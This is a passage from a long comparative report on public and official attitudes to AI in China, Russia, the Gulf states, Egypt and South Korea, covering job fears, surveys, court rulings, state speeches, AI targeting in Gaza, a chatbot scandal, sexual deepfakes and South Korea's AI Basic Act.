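The most prominent worry among young and educated people is about careers. In 2025 the *People's Daily* reported that 71.59 per cent of young respondents were concerned about "high-quality employment and the impact of AI technology", second only to housing and living costs. The question combined AI with employment generally, so the figure doesn't show how many were worried about AI itself. In a survey of more than 3,000 internet users by the technology company Tencent's research institute, nearly 80 per cent feared that AI would devalue their skills, and younger people were more anxious about their careers. One software developer made a program called colleague.skill, advertised as a way to "distill" co-workers so that they remain useful after AI has replaced them.

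This anxiety is probably less common in the rest of the workforce. ChinaTalk estimates very roughly that 72 per cent of Chinese workers have jobs that require physical presence, compared with 47 per cent of Americans. In NPR's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026), a graduate student named Wu says that AI intensifies an already fierce competition for jobs. She follows news about AI every day. "Keep learning," she said. "Otherwise … you might be left behind."

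The essay in Asterisk traces this attitude to the 1990s, when the government restructured state enterprises. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs. People called these layoffs *xiagang* (下岗), "stepping down from the post". In Tiexi, an industrial district of the north-eastern city of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers lost their jobs. Many lost much more than a wage, because the work unit had also provided housing, medical care, schools and pensions. Meanwhile, the south-eastern coast grew rich, and many people concluded that those who had lost out were lazy or unskilled.

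The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the resulting outlook a "last bus" mentality, in which people rush to join every new trend because they fear there won't be another. An outside observer could easily mistake this for pure enthusiasm. People once rushed to learn English, and later coding. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses, and in 2026 thousands queued outside technology companies to have engineers install OpenClaw, an AI agent, even though the government had warned about its security.

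Courts have given workers some protection. A financial technology company in Hangzhou told a quality inspection supervisor named Zhou that AI could do his work, and offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000. When he refused, it dismissed him. Zhou won in arbitration and in two courts, and the company had to pay him more than 260,000 yuan. In an earlier Beijing case, an arbitration panel reasoned that adopting AI was the company's own business choice, not an uncontrollable event, so the company couldn't make the employee bear the consequences, as NPR's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026) reported. Neither case stops companies from adopting AI.

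Caixin's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* (2026) described the Hangzhou ruling as a significant precedent. But Chinese courts are not independent, and a ruling's national importance depends largely on whether higher officials want to publicise it. Officials gave both cases the label "representative case", and state media covered the Hangzhou ruling widely, so the ruling is better evidence of what Beijing wants from employers than of workers' power. Liu Qingfeng, a technology entrepreneur and member of China's legislature, has proposed a government insurance programme for people who lose their jobs to AI. For now, officials mainly encourage companies to hold off on layoffs, according to The New York Times' *Fired over AI, vindicated by court* (2026).

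Workers can sue and complain, but they can't organise independently. All legal unions belong to a federation under the party's control, and when workers in Shenzhen tried to form their own union in 2018, the authorities jailed some of those involved.

### What students at two elite universities think

In April 2024 two researchers affiliated with Peking University surveyed 1,028 students, about half from their own university and half from Tsinghua. The students were optimistic about AI, but more than a third supported a worldwide pause in developing large systems:

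| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% | 7.5% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85.3% | 6.0% |
| AI will be developed safely without US-China cooperation | 25.7% | 60.7% |
| The world should pause large AI systems for at least six months | 35.2% | 43.3% |
| AI could threaten the existence of the human race | 17.3% | 63.7% |

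The remaining students were neutral or unsure. When asked which potential risk of AI concerned them most, 26.6 per cent of students chose surveillance, the most common answer, and existential risk came second. But they ranked AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics.

The answer about surveillance is the most revealing, because people can't safely criticise state surveillance in public. It suggests that people have some worries that public debate leaves out. However, the question didn't specify state surveillance, so some students may have been thinking of companies.

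The researchers recruited students through online forums restricted to members of each university and paid them 3 to 20 yuan through WeChat, China's main messaging app. This kept out bots and repeat answers, but students may not have felt anonymous because they had to give a WeChat ID. The students are far from typical of the population, and they answered before the Chinese company DeepSeek's success in early 2025 made AI a source of national pride.

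### Experience of growth or suppressed dissent?

One explanation of Chinese optimism is that new technology has improved people's lives. Wang Hanyang, a technology writer, told ChinaTalk that Chinese people "truly believe" technology is good. He was speaking over broadband from a town in a remote part of Yunnan province that had got its first motorway a few years earlier. Broadband now reaches 98 per cent of the country's severely impoverished villages. Yaqiu Wang, who attributes the lack of public debate about AI risk to political control, doesn't deny that people find AI useful, but says the government has dismantled the organisations that could have turned private worries into public pressure.

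Political control explains well why Lao's posts disappeared and why China has no independent digital rights groups. Experience of growth can't explain either, though it can explain why people give favourable answers in surveys.

The lack of protest against data centres in China has more than one possible cause. A student who did fieldwork in Guizhou, a province with many data centres, found that residents were neither hostile to them nor proud of them. Residents told her that the centres had "pretty much no impact" on ordinary people. People in China also have weak property rights and few ways to block a building project, so they have little reason to form a strong opinion about one.

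Asterisk's essay complicates both accounts, because someone who says AI has more benefits than drawbacks may mean that nobody can risk missing out on it. Trust in AI is also ambiguous. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026) used nationally representative Chinese data and found that people can trust AI without seeing less risk in it, which it calls "vigilant trust".

Differences between generations somewhat support the economic explanation. Young people live under the same censorship as their parents, but they have faced slower growth and a worse job market, and they report more anxiety about AI. However, they are also looking for the office jobs that AI threatens most, so their anxiety may have little to do with how much growth they have experienced.

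Comparing regions would be a better test. Censorship is broadly the same in Shenyang and Guangzhou, but in the 1990s many families in Shenyang were ruined while many in Guangzhou grew richer. If experience of growth produces optimism, people in the north-east should be less optimistic about AI than people of the same age, education and occupation in the south-east. If people in both regions give the same answers, local experience of growth matters less than supporters of this explanation think.

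A list experiment could estimate how many people hide their opinions. Researchers give half of the respondents four harmless statements, and the other half the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I worry about how the government uses AI". Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, not which ones. If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.3, about 30 per cent agree with the sensitive statement. If only 10 per cent agree when asked directly, roughly 20 per cent of people are hiding their opinion. Like any anonymous survey, this method can't show whether censorship kept people from forming worries in the first place. To study that, researchers would need to compare opinions before and after information becomes available, as it did with the Xiaomi crash.

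An experiment from April 2026 could help show whose warnings about AI people take seriously. In *Data for*, a manuscript on who defines the risks of AI, Zhang (2026) showed 635 Chinese adults from an online panel an invented Weibo post about an AI risk for 40 seconds. Each post described either a "visible" or an "invisible" risk and came from one of six sources: an AI, scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media or popular science commentators. Participants rated their trust in AI before and after, and also their fear of it. The June 2026 release contains the raw data but no findings. With twelve groups of about 53 people, only fairly large differences between individual groups could be distinguished from chance. If warnings from governments cause the most fear, that could mean people trust the government most, or feel safest admitting a fear it has already approved.

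## Russia and the Middle East: official speech and its critics

Much of what outsiders know about AI debates in Russia and the Gulf monarchies comes from speeches, strategies and state media. As in China, these sources mainly show what the government wants, but they can also show whom it hopes to persuade. In November 2025, for example, someone paid to reach readers in Doha with an article on President Vladimir Putin's AI policy, published in the Qatari newspaper The Peninsula as *AI-based solutions are crucial to state, technological, and value sovereignty of country* (2025). When a state broadcaster repeats a warning about AI, other people can probably repeat it safely.

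Officials seldom mention harm that their own government does with AI. Polls, people's behaviour and critics beyond the government's reach provide some of the information that officials leave out.

### Russia: from ruling the world to losing access

On 1 September 2017, the first day of the school year, Putin told pupils that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". The danger he had in mind was another country taking that lead. He added that he wouldn't want anyone to have a monopoly, and that Russia would share what it learned, as it did with nuclear technology.

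The national strategy that Putin signed in October 2019 was less dramatic. It aimed to raise living standards, protect national security, make the economy competitive and put Russia among the world's leaders in AI by 2030. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko later told a conference that Russia must lead in using AI as well as creating it, according to HSE, a Moscow university.

Culture became central to Russian official speech on AI in November 2023, when Putin spoke at AI Journey, a yearly conference held by the state-controlled bank Sber. The independent Russian outlet Meduza summarised his argument in *‘Cancellation in the digital space’* (2023). Putin argued that a machine working from only English-language data may conclude that Russia, with its science, music and literature, "simply does not exist". He called this the cancellation of Russian culture and a kind of xenophobia, and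 proposed building Russian models based on traditional values. GZERO Media reported that he also called foreign dominance of the technology in Russia unacceptable and promised a more ambitious strategy.

The technical part of the charge is reasonable. A model trained mostly on English text will probably know less about Russian literature, and may describe Russian history as English-language writers do. Calling this "xenophobia" goes further, because it treats a gap in the data as hostility.

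The revised strategy of February 2024 included a target to raise the share of citizens who trust AI from 55 per cent in 2022 to at least 80 per cent in 2030. This target gives the government a reason to welcome optimistic polls.

In 2025 Putin described language models as a means of influencing people's worldviews and "shaping the semantic space of entire countries", according to TASS's *Russia cannot allow critical dependence on foreign AI technologies — Putin*. He called for a national task force to coordinate work on Russian models. In *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force*, Bryanski (2025) linked this call to Putin's concern for sovereignty.

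By the conference of November 2026, Putin was speaking of the sovereignty of Russians' thoughts and values, the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı reported in *Putin, yabancı yapay zeka teknolojilerine bağımlılık konusunda uyardı*. He said that science had that year confirmed what had been an intuitive fear (Telyashev, 2026, *Путин предупредил об угрозе навязывания чужих ценностей через нейросети*). Researchers can test whether a model's answers lean towards Western values. Putin's claim also depends on millions of users absorbing those values without noticing, which is much harder to establish.

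In a speech reported in Kommersant's *Путин призвал обучать ИИ-модели на отечественных ценностях* (2026), Putin said Russia should preserve its identity and also prove the advantage of its values. Russian models would then do abroad roughly what he accuses Western models of doing in Russia, so he doesn't object to influence as such.

Reports of this speech disagree about Putin's old remark that the leader in AI will rule the world. In Infox.ru's *Страна-лидер в ИИ станет властелином миро — Путин* (2026), he repeats it. In Anadolu Ajansı's account, he recalls it, then says that the situation has changed fundamentally and that having the most advanced AI no longer guarantees technological superiority. Infox.ru published within minutes of the first news of the speech, so it may have missed this qualification. The newer position suits Russia better, because its models are well behind the American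 and Chinese ones.

In Russian official thinking, the main danger is falling behind. If AI brings power, a country that stops building it gives power to others, and Putin said in 2023 that anything Russia banned would develop elsewhere. If models also carry values, buying foreign ones would bring in foreign influence. By this reasoning, the only safe course is to build Russian models quickly, which leaves little room for a pause to study loss of control.

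### The war in Ukraine and the shortage of workers

The war has given Russians a concrete example of dependence on foreign technology. Putin warned in 2026 that outsiders could "press a button, and everything stops working". He recalled that foreign partners had "simply left" and put Russian companies in a difficult position. In the passage quoted in Kommersant's *Путин* (2026), he didn't mention the invasion of Ukraine, which is why most of them left. Being cut off is still a realistic fear, because sanctions restrict Russia's access to critical imports, as an economist quoted by Fortune (2026) pointed out, and OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia.

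The army and the arms industry also compete with civilian employers for workers, according to Gallup (2026). This changes how officials can talk about unemployment. Putin said that AI agents had begun to replace junior employees and would replace mid-level ones in the foreseeable future. He presented AI as a way to cope with a shrinking population and a lack of labour, whereas in other countries the same prediction would be a warning.

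Ordinary Russians see the job market differently. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 58 per cent said it was a bad time to find a job where they lived, and only 35 per cent a good one. The head of VCIOM, the state-owned polling organisation, says Russians, unlike Westerners, are sure AI can't replace them at work (RIA Novosti, *Россияне уверены, что ИИ не заменит их на работе, рассказал глава ВЦИОМ*, 2026). But in a survey by the bank VTB, about a quarter of respondents feared losing their jobs to AI within five to ten years, though only 7 per cent had come across a case of this happening (www1.ru, *A Quarter of Russians Fear Losing Their Jobs Due to AI*, 2026).

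### What Russians tell pollsters

In May 2026, VCIOM surveyed 1,600 Russian adults online, using questions from a Pew survey of Americans. The results appeared in VCIOM's *ИИ, который тревожит (американцев) и воодушевляет (россиян)* ("AI that worries (Americans) and inspires (Russians)") and in www1.ru's *Love, Faith, and Power* (2026).

| Opinion | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Excited about the spread of AI | 21% | 10% |
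| Rate its benefits to society as high | 41% | 25% |
| Rate its risks to society as high | 52% | 57% |
| Rate its risks as very high | 15% | 25% |
| Fear people will stop doing things for themselves | 78% | 82% |
| Would not allow AI in governing the country | 59% | 60% |

VCIOM's title exaggerates the contrast. The shares of people who see high benefits differ by 16 points between the two countries, but the shares who see high risks differ by only five. The Melbourne survey found a similar pattern between emerging and advanced economies. Russians do seem less intensely worried, judging by the share who called the risks very high.

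Many Russians take the risk of losing control of AI seriously. In an online poll of 1,800 adults in November 2026, 60 per cent called the fear that AI could escape human control justified, and 31 per cent called it exaggerated. The share who called it justified rose with age, from 49 per cent of people under 30 to 68 per cent of those over 60, according to Lenta.ru's *В России испугались потери контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026). It was also slightly higher among graduates than among others, so lack of education doesn't explain the fear.

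Opinions about foreign AI are harder to interpret. In a December 2025 VCIOM poll, 44 per cent of Russians chose domestic systems over foreign ones, and 22 per cent chose foreign. But ChatGPT was the most widely used model, at 38 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for Sber's GigaChat, as TASS reported. Some people may have given a state pollster the patriotic answer, while others may sincerely want a Russian model but find the American one better. Either way, the threat to Russian values doesn't seem to keep many people away from ChatGPT.

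TASS reported another survey in which Russians were more concerned about excessive data collection by companies than by state agencies. They may really worry more about companies, but complaining about companies is also much safer than complaining about the state.

### A permitted apocalypse

On the day of Putin's 2026 speech, Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, gave a far darker one. He said that AI might come to regard people as an unnecessary link in the production chain, and that the prophecy of the apocalypse had never seemed so close. The state broadcaster's website carried the warning (Ananyeva 2026, *Патриарх Кирилл*), so fear of human extinction is a permitted subject in Russia, as it is in China.

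Patriarch Kirill called AI more powerful than nuclear energy. He believes that humans can keep control of it only through will and morality, which depend on faith in God, and that Russia has a special responsibility to the world because it has kept a religious outlook. He has also urged the state to control AI development strictly, and in October 2026 the Russian Orthodox Church proposed that church and state regulate AI-generated content together, according to Kommersant's *Патриарх Кирилл связал приближение апокалипсиса с развитием ИИ* (2026). Another senior cleric, Metropolitan Tikhon of Crimea, said the danger lay in people who would control AI for selfish ends, according to RT's *Митрополит Тихон* (2026).

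Putin and Kirill disagree only in part. Strict control is hard to combine with Putin's wish for faster adoption, and Kirill fears AI itself, while Putin fears its foreign owners. But both give Russia a mission, and neither speech, as reported, treated the Russian state's own surveillance as a danger.

### The Gulf: what comes after oil

In 2015 Mohamed bin Zayed, then crown prince of Abu Dhabi, told an audience that if the United Arab Emirates (UAE) invested well, it would celebrate when it shipped its last barrel of oil in fifty years' time. AI has since become one of its main investments. In October 2017, a month after Putin's remark to the schoolchildren, the UAE appointed Omar Al Olama, aged 27, as the world's first minister for AI. The country's strategy for 2031 aims to make it a world leader in AI. The objectives include attracting talent, improving government services and offering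 the country as a place to test new systems.

Saudi Arabia also sees AI as a way to depend less on oil. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched Vision 2030, a plan to diversify the economy, in 2016, and said at the time that his country was addicted to oil. The Saudi data and AI authority later counted 66 of the plan's 96 goals as related to data and AI. In May 2025 the crown prince launched Humain, a state-owned company that builds data centres and Arabic-language models. Oil remains part of the plan because it pays for the chips, which run on the kingdom's cheap energy. In effect, the Gulf states hope to sell computing abroad, as they do oil.

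Al Olama uses history to argue for moving fast. At a business forum in 2023 he said that the Middle East had fallen behind because it banned the printing press for 200 years, partly to protect calligraphers' jobs. Historians dispute whether the Ottoman sultans ever imposed such a ban. In his account, caution caused the region's decline, which makes regulation look riskier than the technology.

Gulf officials acknowledge some of AI's dangers. The UAE's 2024 AI charter and Saudi Arabia's 2023 AI ethics principles cover bias, privacy, safety and human oversight, but say little about the state as a source of harm. In 2019 The New York Times reported that American officials believed ToTok, a messaging app popular in the UAE, was a spying tool for the Emirati government. The app's developers denied this. Residents who debated such harm publicly would run a serious risk, since both countries have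 jailed people for what they wrote online.

Migrant labour is the other large omission. Nearly nine in ten residents of the UAE are foreigners, and most can stay only while they have work or a sponsor. If AI replaces a foreign clerk who can't find another job, the clerk has to leave, and the loss appears in Indian or Egyptian unemployment figures, if anywhere. Gulf governments can therefore promise that automation will benefit their citizens without facing many of the people it displaces.

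The plans also depend on the region being safe from attack. In May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced plans for a five-gigawatt campus of data centres in Abu Dhabi. A month later Iran fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar, and in September Israel bombed a meeting of Hamas leaders in Doha. In March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Amazon said that drone strikes had damaged its data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. The ethics charters, which set out principles for developers, had not addressed this risk. A data centre can't be moved out of range, so air defence and spare capacity abroad become part of its cost. The Gulf still has money and energy, but investors can no longer assume it will be stable.

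### Gaza and the argument over AI targeting

Elsewhere in the region, the most urgent debate about AI has been about its use in killing. In 2023 Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli army, said proudly that one system could produce 100 targets a day in Gaza, where intelligence officers had once produced 50 a year. During the war that began that October, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers about another system, Lavender, for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call. They said that it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, which would mean up to about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. They also said that officers often spent around 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike.

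The army replied that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, that it did not use AI to identify terrorists, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders have not been able to inspect the system, so the dispute sets anonymous testimony against an official denial. One of the officers defended the method, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had just lost a friend. His argument about human judgement in war is serious, but it is much weaker if people rarely check the machine's recommendations.

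Much of the Israeli argument concerns accuracy and oversight. Palestinian digital rights groups such as 7amleh object first to the surveillance that supplied the data. In their view, a more accurate system would still be unjust, because Palestinians never agreed to the collection of their calls, movements and faces. Other Arab critics have focused on the companies that supply the technology. In April 2025 Ibtihal Aboussad, a Moroccan engineer at Microsoft, interrupted the company's anniversary event to accuse it of helping the Israeli army, and lost her job. That September Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit after reports that the unit had stored masses of Palestinian phone calls on the company's servers. Microsoft had invested 1.5 billion dollars in the Emirati AI firm G42 in 2024, which gives the UAE an economic reason to avoid the subject in its speeches on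 AI.

### Islamic ethics, and Egypt's different problem

Muslim scholars who write about AI often begin with the higher objectives of Islamic law, traditionally the protection of religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. Amana Raquib and colleagues used this framework in *Islamic virtue-based ethics for artificial intelligence* (2022) to argue that developers should judge a system by its purposes and the character it encourages, as well as by rules. An app designed to be addictive could be faulted for harming the intellect, and careless targeting for endangering life.

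Institutional statements have been milder. Abdallah bin Bayyah, who chairs the UAE's fatwa council, signed the Vatican-backed Rome Call for AI Ethics in 2023 alongside Jewish and Catholic representatives. In 2024 the Saudi AI authority and ICESCO, an intergovernmental organisation of Muslim countries, issued the Riyadh Charter on AI for the Islamic world. Egypt's fatwa authority devoted its 2025 international conference to muftis (jurists who give religious rulings) in the age of AI, where AI was described as an aid to scholars but not a substitute for them. These bodies' principles could support criticism of governments, but the bodies rarely make it, perhaps because states sponsor or supervise most of them.

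Egypt shares a language and a majority religion with the Gulf states and restricts speech about as heavily, but it has over 100 million people and no comparable oil wealth, so it can't spend enough to lead the AI industry. Its second AI strategy, launched in January 2025, concentrates on training specialists, supporting start-ups and raising the technology sector's share of the economy to 7.7 per cent by 2030. Job loss is a more awkward subject in Egypt than in Abu Dhabi because the workers are citizens, and many graduates work in call centres, where AI could replace them. Egypt's economic position explains this difference from the Gulf better than culture or censorship does.

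### Power and renewal

In his speeches, Putin describes AI as an instrument of power that hostile countries may use against Russia. Gulf leaders present it as a means of national renewal, with foreign companies as partners. None of them discuss state surveillance, probably because Russia and the Gulf monarchies all depend on oil or gas and restrict criticism. The countries differ most clearly in their access to American technology. Russia lost much of its access after 2022, while the UAE and Saudi Arabia have negotiated for more.

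Russian and Gulf accounts of AI also overlap. Like Gulf leaders, Putin sees a chance for renewal in AI, which he hopes will make up for Russia's shrinking population. Saudi Arabia's Humain advertises a chatbot rooted in Islamic and Saudi values, which addresses a cultural worry similar to Putin's. Access to American chips also seems to shape how leaders talk about AI. If it does, Emirati and Saudi leaders would begin to sound more like Putin once Washington stopped selling them chips.

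## South Korea: public reaction from AlphaGo to the deepfake crisis

South Koreans can criticise AI companies and their own government openly, so their country's record is far better evidence of public reactions than Russia's or the Gulf's. Their main worry has changed repeatedly. In ten years they have argued over a lost Go match, a chatbot's hate speech, sexual deepfakes, AI textbooks and humanoid robots in car factories. The country's deeper values can hardly have changed as often, so they probably don't explain these shifts.

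### AlphaGo and the fear of falling behind

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul. Lee was one of the world's strongest Go players and a national celebrity, and most commentators had expected him to win. One Korean headline announced the "horrifying evolution" of AI. A newspaper's Go correspondent described a gloomy night when many people drank, according to the South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal*.

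Two days after the last game, the government promised about 1 trillion won (then about $860 million) for AI research over five years. Officials are unlikely to have planned so large a programme in two days, so the match probably affected its timing and publicity more than its contents. Still, Park Dae-keun, an economist at Hanyang University, told the NZ Herald that the government had paid little attention to AI before the match, and that afterwards investing in it became "a popular government catchphrase".

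Although the headline was about a machine that had become frighteningly capable, the money was meant to help South Korea catch up with the countries that could build one. China's best player, Ke Jie, lost to AlphaGo in May 2017, two months before China published its AI development plan. South Korea and China thus both treated the same kind of defeat as a reason to invest, despite their very different political systems.

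### Lee Luda and the private messages

In December 2020, the Seoul start-up Scatter Lab released Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student. It attracted more than 750,000 users within a month, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*. The chatbot told one user that it "really hates" lesbians and used a racial slur for Black people, The Next Web's *Chatbot shut down after saying it ‘really hates lesbians’* (2021) reported. Scatter Lab suspended it in January 2021.

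By then users had also begun to ask what data the chatbot had been trained on. Scatter Lab ran two apps that analysed users' conversations on KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging service, partly to judge how much a partner cared for them. It had used about 9.4 billion sentences from some 600,000 users to build Lee Luda, without removing or encrypting personal details, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. The data included information on 200,000 children under 14, and some of the training data, with names, ended up on the code-sharing site GitHub, Verdict reported.

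In April 2021 the privacy regulator found eight violations and fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, or about 170 won (15 US cents) per user. It was the regulator's first penalty against an AI company for misusing personal data. Some users also sued, and a district court's June 2025 ruling was under appeal, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*.

The hate speech caused the first outcry, but the official penalty was for misusing data. South Korea had a privacy law and a regulator to enforce it, but no general law against discrimination. Existing law therefore influenced which part of the scandal officials treated as an AI risk.

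### Sexual deepfakes

In August 2024 journalists and internet users found networks of Telegram groups in which members shared sexual deepfakes of women they knew. Many groups were organised by school or university. Members of one group that targeted female soldiers called the women "munitions". Volunteers compiled lists of schools with alleged victims. The lists spread quickly, although ABC News' *In South Korea, deepfake porn wrecks women's lives and deepens gender conflict* noted that nobody had formally verified them. On 30 August masked activists protested in Seoul's Gangnam district.

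Police recorded 297 sexual deepfake cases in the first seven months of 2024, compared with 180 in all of 2023, according to OPB's *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes* (2024). By 14 October they had 921 reports and 474 suspects, four-fifths of them teenagers. More than half of the reports came after a police crackdown began in late August, according to The Korea Herald's *South Korean police nab 474 suspects over deepfake sex crimes*. Police then received about five times as many reports per week as they had earlier in the year. The crimes are unlikely to have increased so suddenly, so victims had probably become more willing to report them or had only just discovered the images.

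The National Assembly changed the law within weeks. Prosecutors no longer have to prove that someone who made a sexual deepfake intended to distribute it, and possessing or viewing one is now a crime, according to The Star's *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes* (2025). The maximum sentence for making or distributing deepfakes rose from five to seven years in prison. ABC News reported that a government task force also sought undercover investigations in cases with adult victims, and heavier use of fines against platforms.

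Women's groups argued that the deepfakes were violence against women carried out with a new tool. The victims were mostly women and girls, and the suspects mostly boys and young men. South Korea had already had scandals over hidden cameras in public facilities and over Telegram chat rooms whose operators blackmailed women and girls into making degrading sexual content (CNN, 2025). AI let abusers do this without a real nude photograph, but it doesn't explain why they targeted women or called them munitions.

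Others thought the alarm was exaggerated. Lee Jun-seok, a conservative lawmaker with many young male supporters, warned against overreacting to reports of a Telegram channel with about 220,000 members that generated fake nude images. He estimated that only about 700 of the members were Korean. His estimate assumed that Koreans were no more common in that channel than on Telegram in general, which he had no way to check. On some mostly male online forums, users accused feminists of using the crisis to stir up hostility against men.

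People also disagreed about the government. President Yoon Suk Yeol ordered the police to eradicate these crimes, but he had won the 2022 election after promising to abolish the gender equality ministry. *Seoul’s bid to curb deepfakes may have scant impact* (2024) warned that using misogyny to win elections would encourage harmful behaviour among some young men. People who saw the crisis mainly as a technical problem could ask for detection software and faster removal of deepfakes, while those who saw it as misogyny also wanted changes in schools, policing and politics.

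Deepfake sex crimes have continued despite harsher punishment. In a 2025 crackdown, police recorded 1,553 deepfake offences, more than any other kind of online sex crime, according to The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (2026). Foreign platforms answered only 58 per cent of the police's requests for data. A Seoul police officer said that many young suspects had treated the images as entertainment for their friends and didn't realise they were committing a serious offence. This account could support either the view that they were thoughtless or the view that they had learned to regard the humiliation of girls as normal.

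### The textbooks that lasted one term

Yoon's government planned AI textbooks that would adapt lessons to each pupil, and in March 2025 schools began using them in some year groups for English, mathematics and computing. Parents and teachers worried about screen time, children's data and the speed of the rollout. The opposition-controlled Assembly had already voted in December 2024 to make the textbooks optional. The acting president vetoed that bill, but the education ministry still let schools choose for the first year, and only about a third adopted them, according to Asia Business Daily's *'AI Digital Textbook Prevention Act' Proposed*.

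Yoon lost office after he declared martial law, and the Democratic Party won the presidency in June 2025. The Korea Herald's *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks* (2025) reported that on 4 August the Assembly removed the software's textbook status and the legal basis for its funding. Publishers warned of layoffs, and the chairman of the Textbook Development Committee told Asia Business Daily that lawmakers should test the software's effectiveness before deciding.

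The project ended because the government changed, not because of an accident or a discovery about AI. The vote is therefore poor evidence that South Koreans had turned against AI in education, especially since the new president was as eager as the old one to promote AI in other areas.

### The AI Basic Act

The Assembly merged 19 bills over four years into a single law on AI, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s Evolving AI Regulations*. It passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. The law promotes the industry as well as regulating it. Its main requirements are:

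- Labelling: companies must tell users when a product relies on generative or "high-impact" AI, and must label realistic AI-made images, sound and video.
- High-impact AI: companies that provide AI in sensitive areas, such as health care, nuclear safety and the assessment of pupils, must manage the risks and ensure human oversight.
- Very large models: developers whose models exceed a computing threshold must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life.
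- Foreign companies: those above certain limits, such as a million daily users in South Korea, must appoint a local representative.

The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000). The science ministry has postponed most fines and investigations for at least a year, except for serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations, according to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency. IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the government deliberately weakened the law through delays and narrow definitions. It also notes that officials renamed the National AI Committee the National AI Strategy Committee, which suggests a move from oversight towards growth.

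Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026) reported that start-ups complained that the law's language was vague and that compliance would hold them back. Civil society groups thought the law was too weak. Minbyun, an association of progressive lawyers, objected that the "users" it protects are often the hospitals, banks and agencies that use AI rather than the patients, borrowers or job applicants the systems evaluate.

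The law does little about the harm that caused the largest protests. Its labelling rules apply to companies, so a teenager who makes a deepfake of a classmate falls under criminal law instead.

Lawmakers soon tried to amend the AI Basic Act. Ahn (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, reported that they introduced nine bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026. One would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security, another would limit what AI agents may do, and a third would treat AI that assigns or manages work as high-impact. Others would relax the rules on labelling and training data. In November the National AI Strategy Committee decided that ministries should generally amend existing laws before writing new ones, and clarify companies' duties instead of adding to them. It also set up a task force on superintelligence, which has until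 June 2027 to propose ten additions to the national AI plan, according to Kim (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*.

The grace period was due to end in January 2027. In December 2026 the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked for a further delay because the government had not settled the detailed criteria (Kim Si-so, 2026, *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”*).

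### Robots and young workers

In January 2026 Hyundai Motor presented plans to deploy Atlas, a humanoid robot, in its factories, starting in the US state of Georgia. Hyundai's union said the company wanted a plant that runs around the clock with "no place for humans". President Lee Jae Myung compared the opposition to the machine-breaking of the steam age. "But once the massive wagon starts rolling, we cannot stop it," he said, according to *Lee calls on workers to swiftly adapt to 'unavoidable' AI robotics era* (The Korea Times, 2026). The Metal Workers' Union asked in reply whether the state's role was just to let the wagon roll. The Kyunghyang Shinmun, a Seoul newspaper, reported that many online commenters sided with the president and that some called the workers "21st-century Luddites".

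The union began a partial strike on 15 July, the first of its kind in the car industry according to Yoo's *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot* (2026). The dispute was over wages and the retirement age as well as robots. By late August the strikes had reduced production by an estimated 55,200 vehicles. According to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026), the two sides tentatively agreed on higher pay and on sharing information about new projects, and both accepted that AI and robotics were essential to the company's survival. By the company's account, the union did not get the veto over robots that it had demanded.

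Young graduates have no such bargaining power. The Bank of Korea reported in August 2026 that the number of employed people aged 15 to 29 had fallen by 285,000 in four years, and that 94 per cent of the loss was in industries highly exposed to AI. People in their fifties gained 173,000 jobs in the same industries. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI Accelerates Youth Unemployment*, the bank warned against blaming AI alone, because companies had hired unusually many people after the pandemic and had long preferred experienced workers. The number of young South Koreans is also shrinking, which reduces youth employment whatever employers do. But that decline can't by itself explain why unemployment among young graduates of four-year universities, at 7.0 per cent, is now 1.6 points higher than among less educated young people, when the two rates used to be similar.

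Asia Business Daily's *Youth Job Market Tightens Further* reported that 48.2 per cent of 1,000 office workers surveyed said AI would replace jobs, as did 58.1 per cent of those in their twenties. The government wants South Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers. In March 2026 it planned to invest 10 trillion won in AI that year through a state fund, partly to create a Korean equivalent of Nvidia, according to Yonhap's *S. Korea eyes 10 tln-won investment in AI sector via state fund*. The fear of falling behind that followed AlphaGo is still an argument for building AI, even though AI threatens the jobs of some people it was supposed to benefit.

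### Why so few South Koreans are mainly concerned

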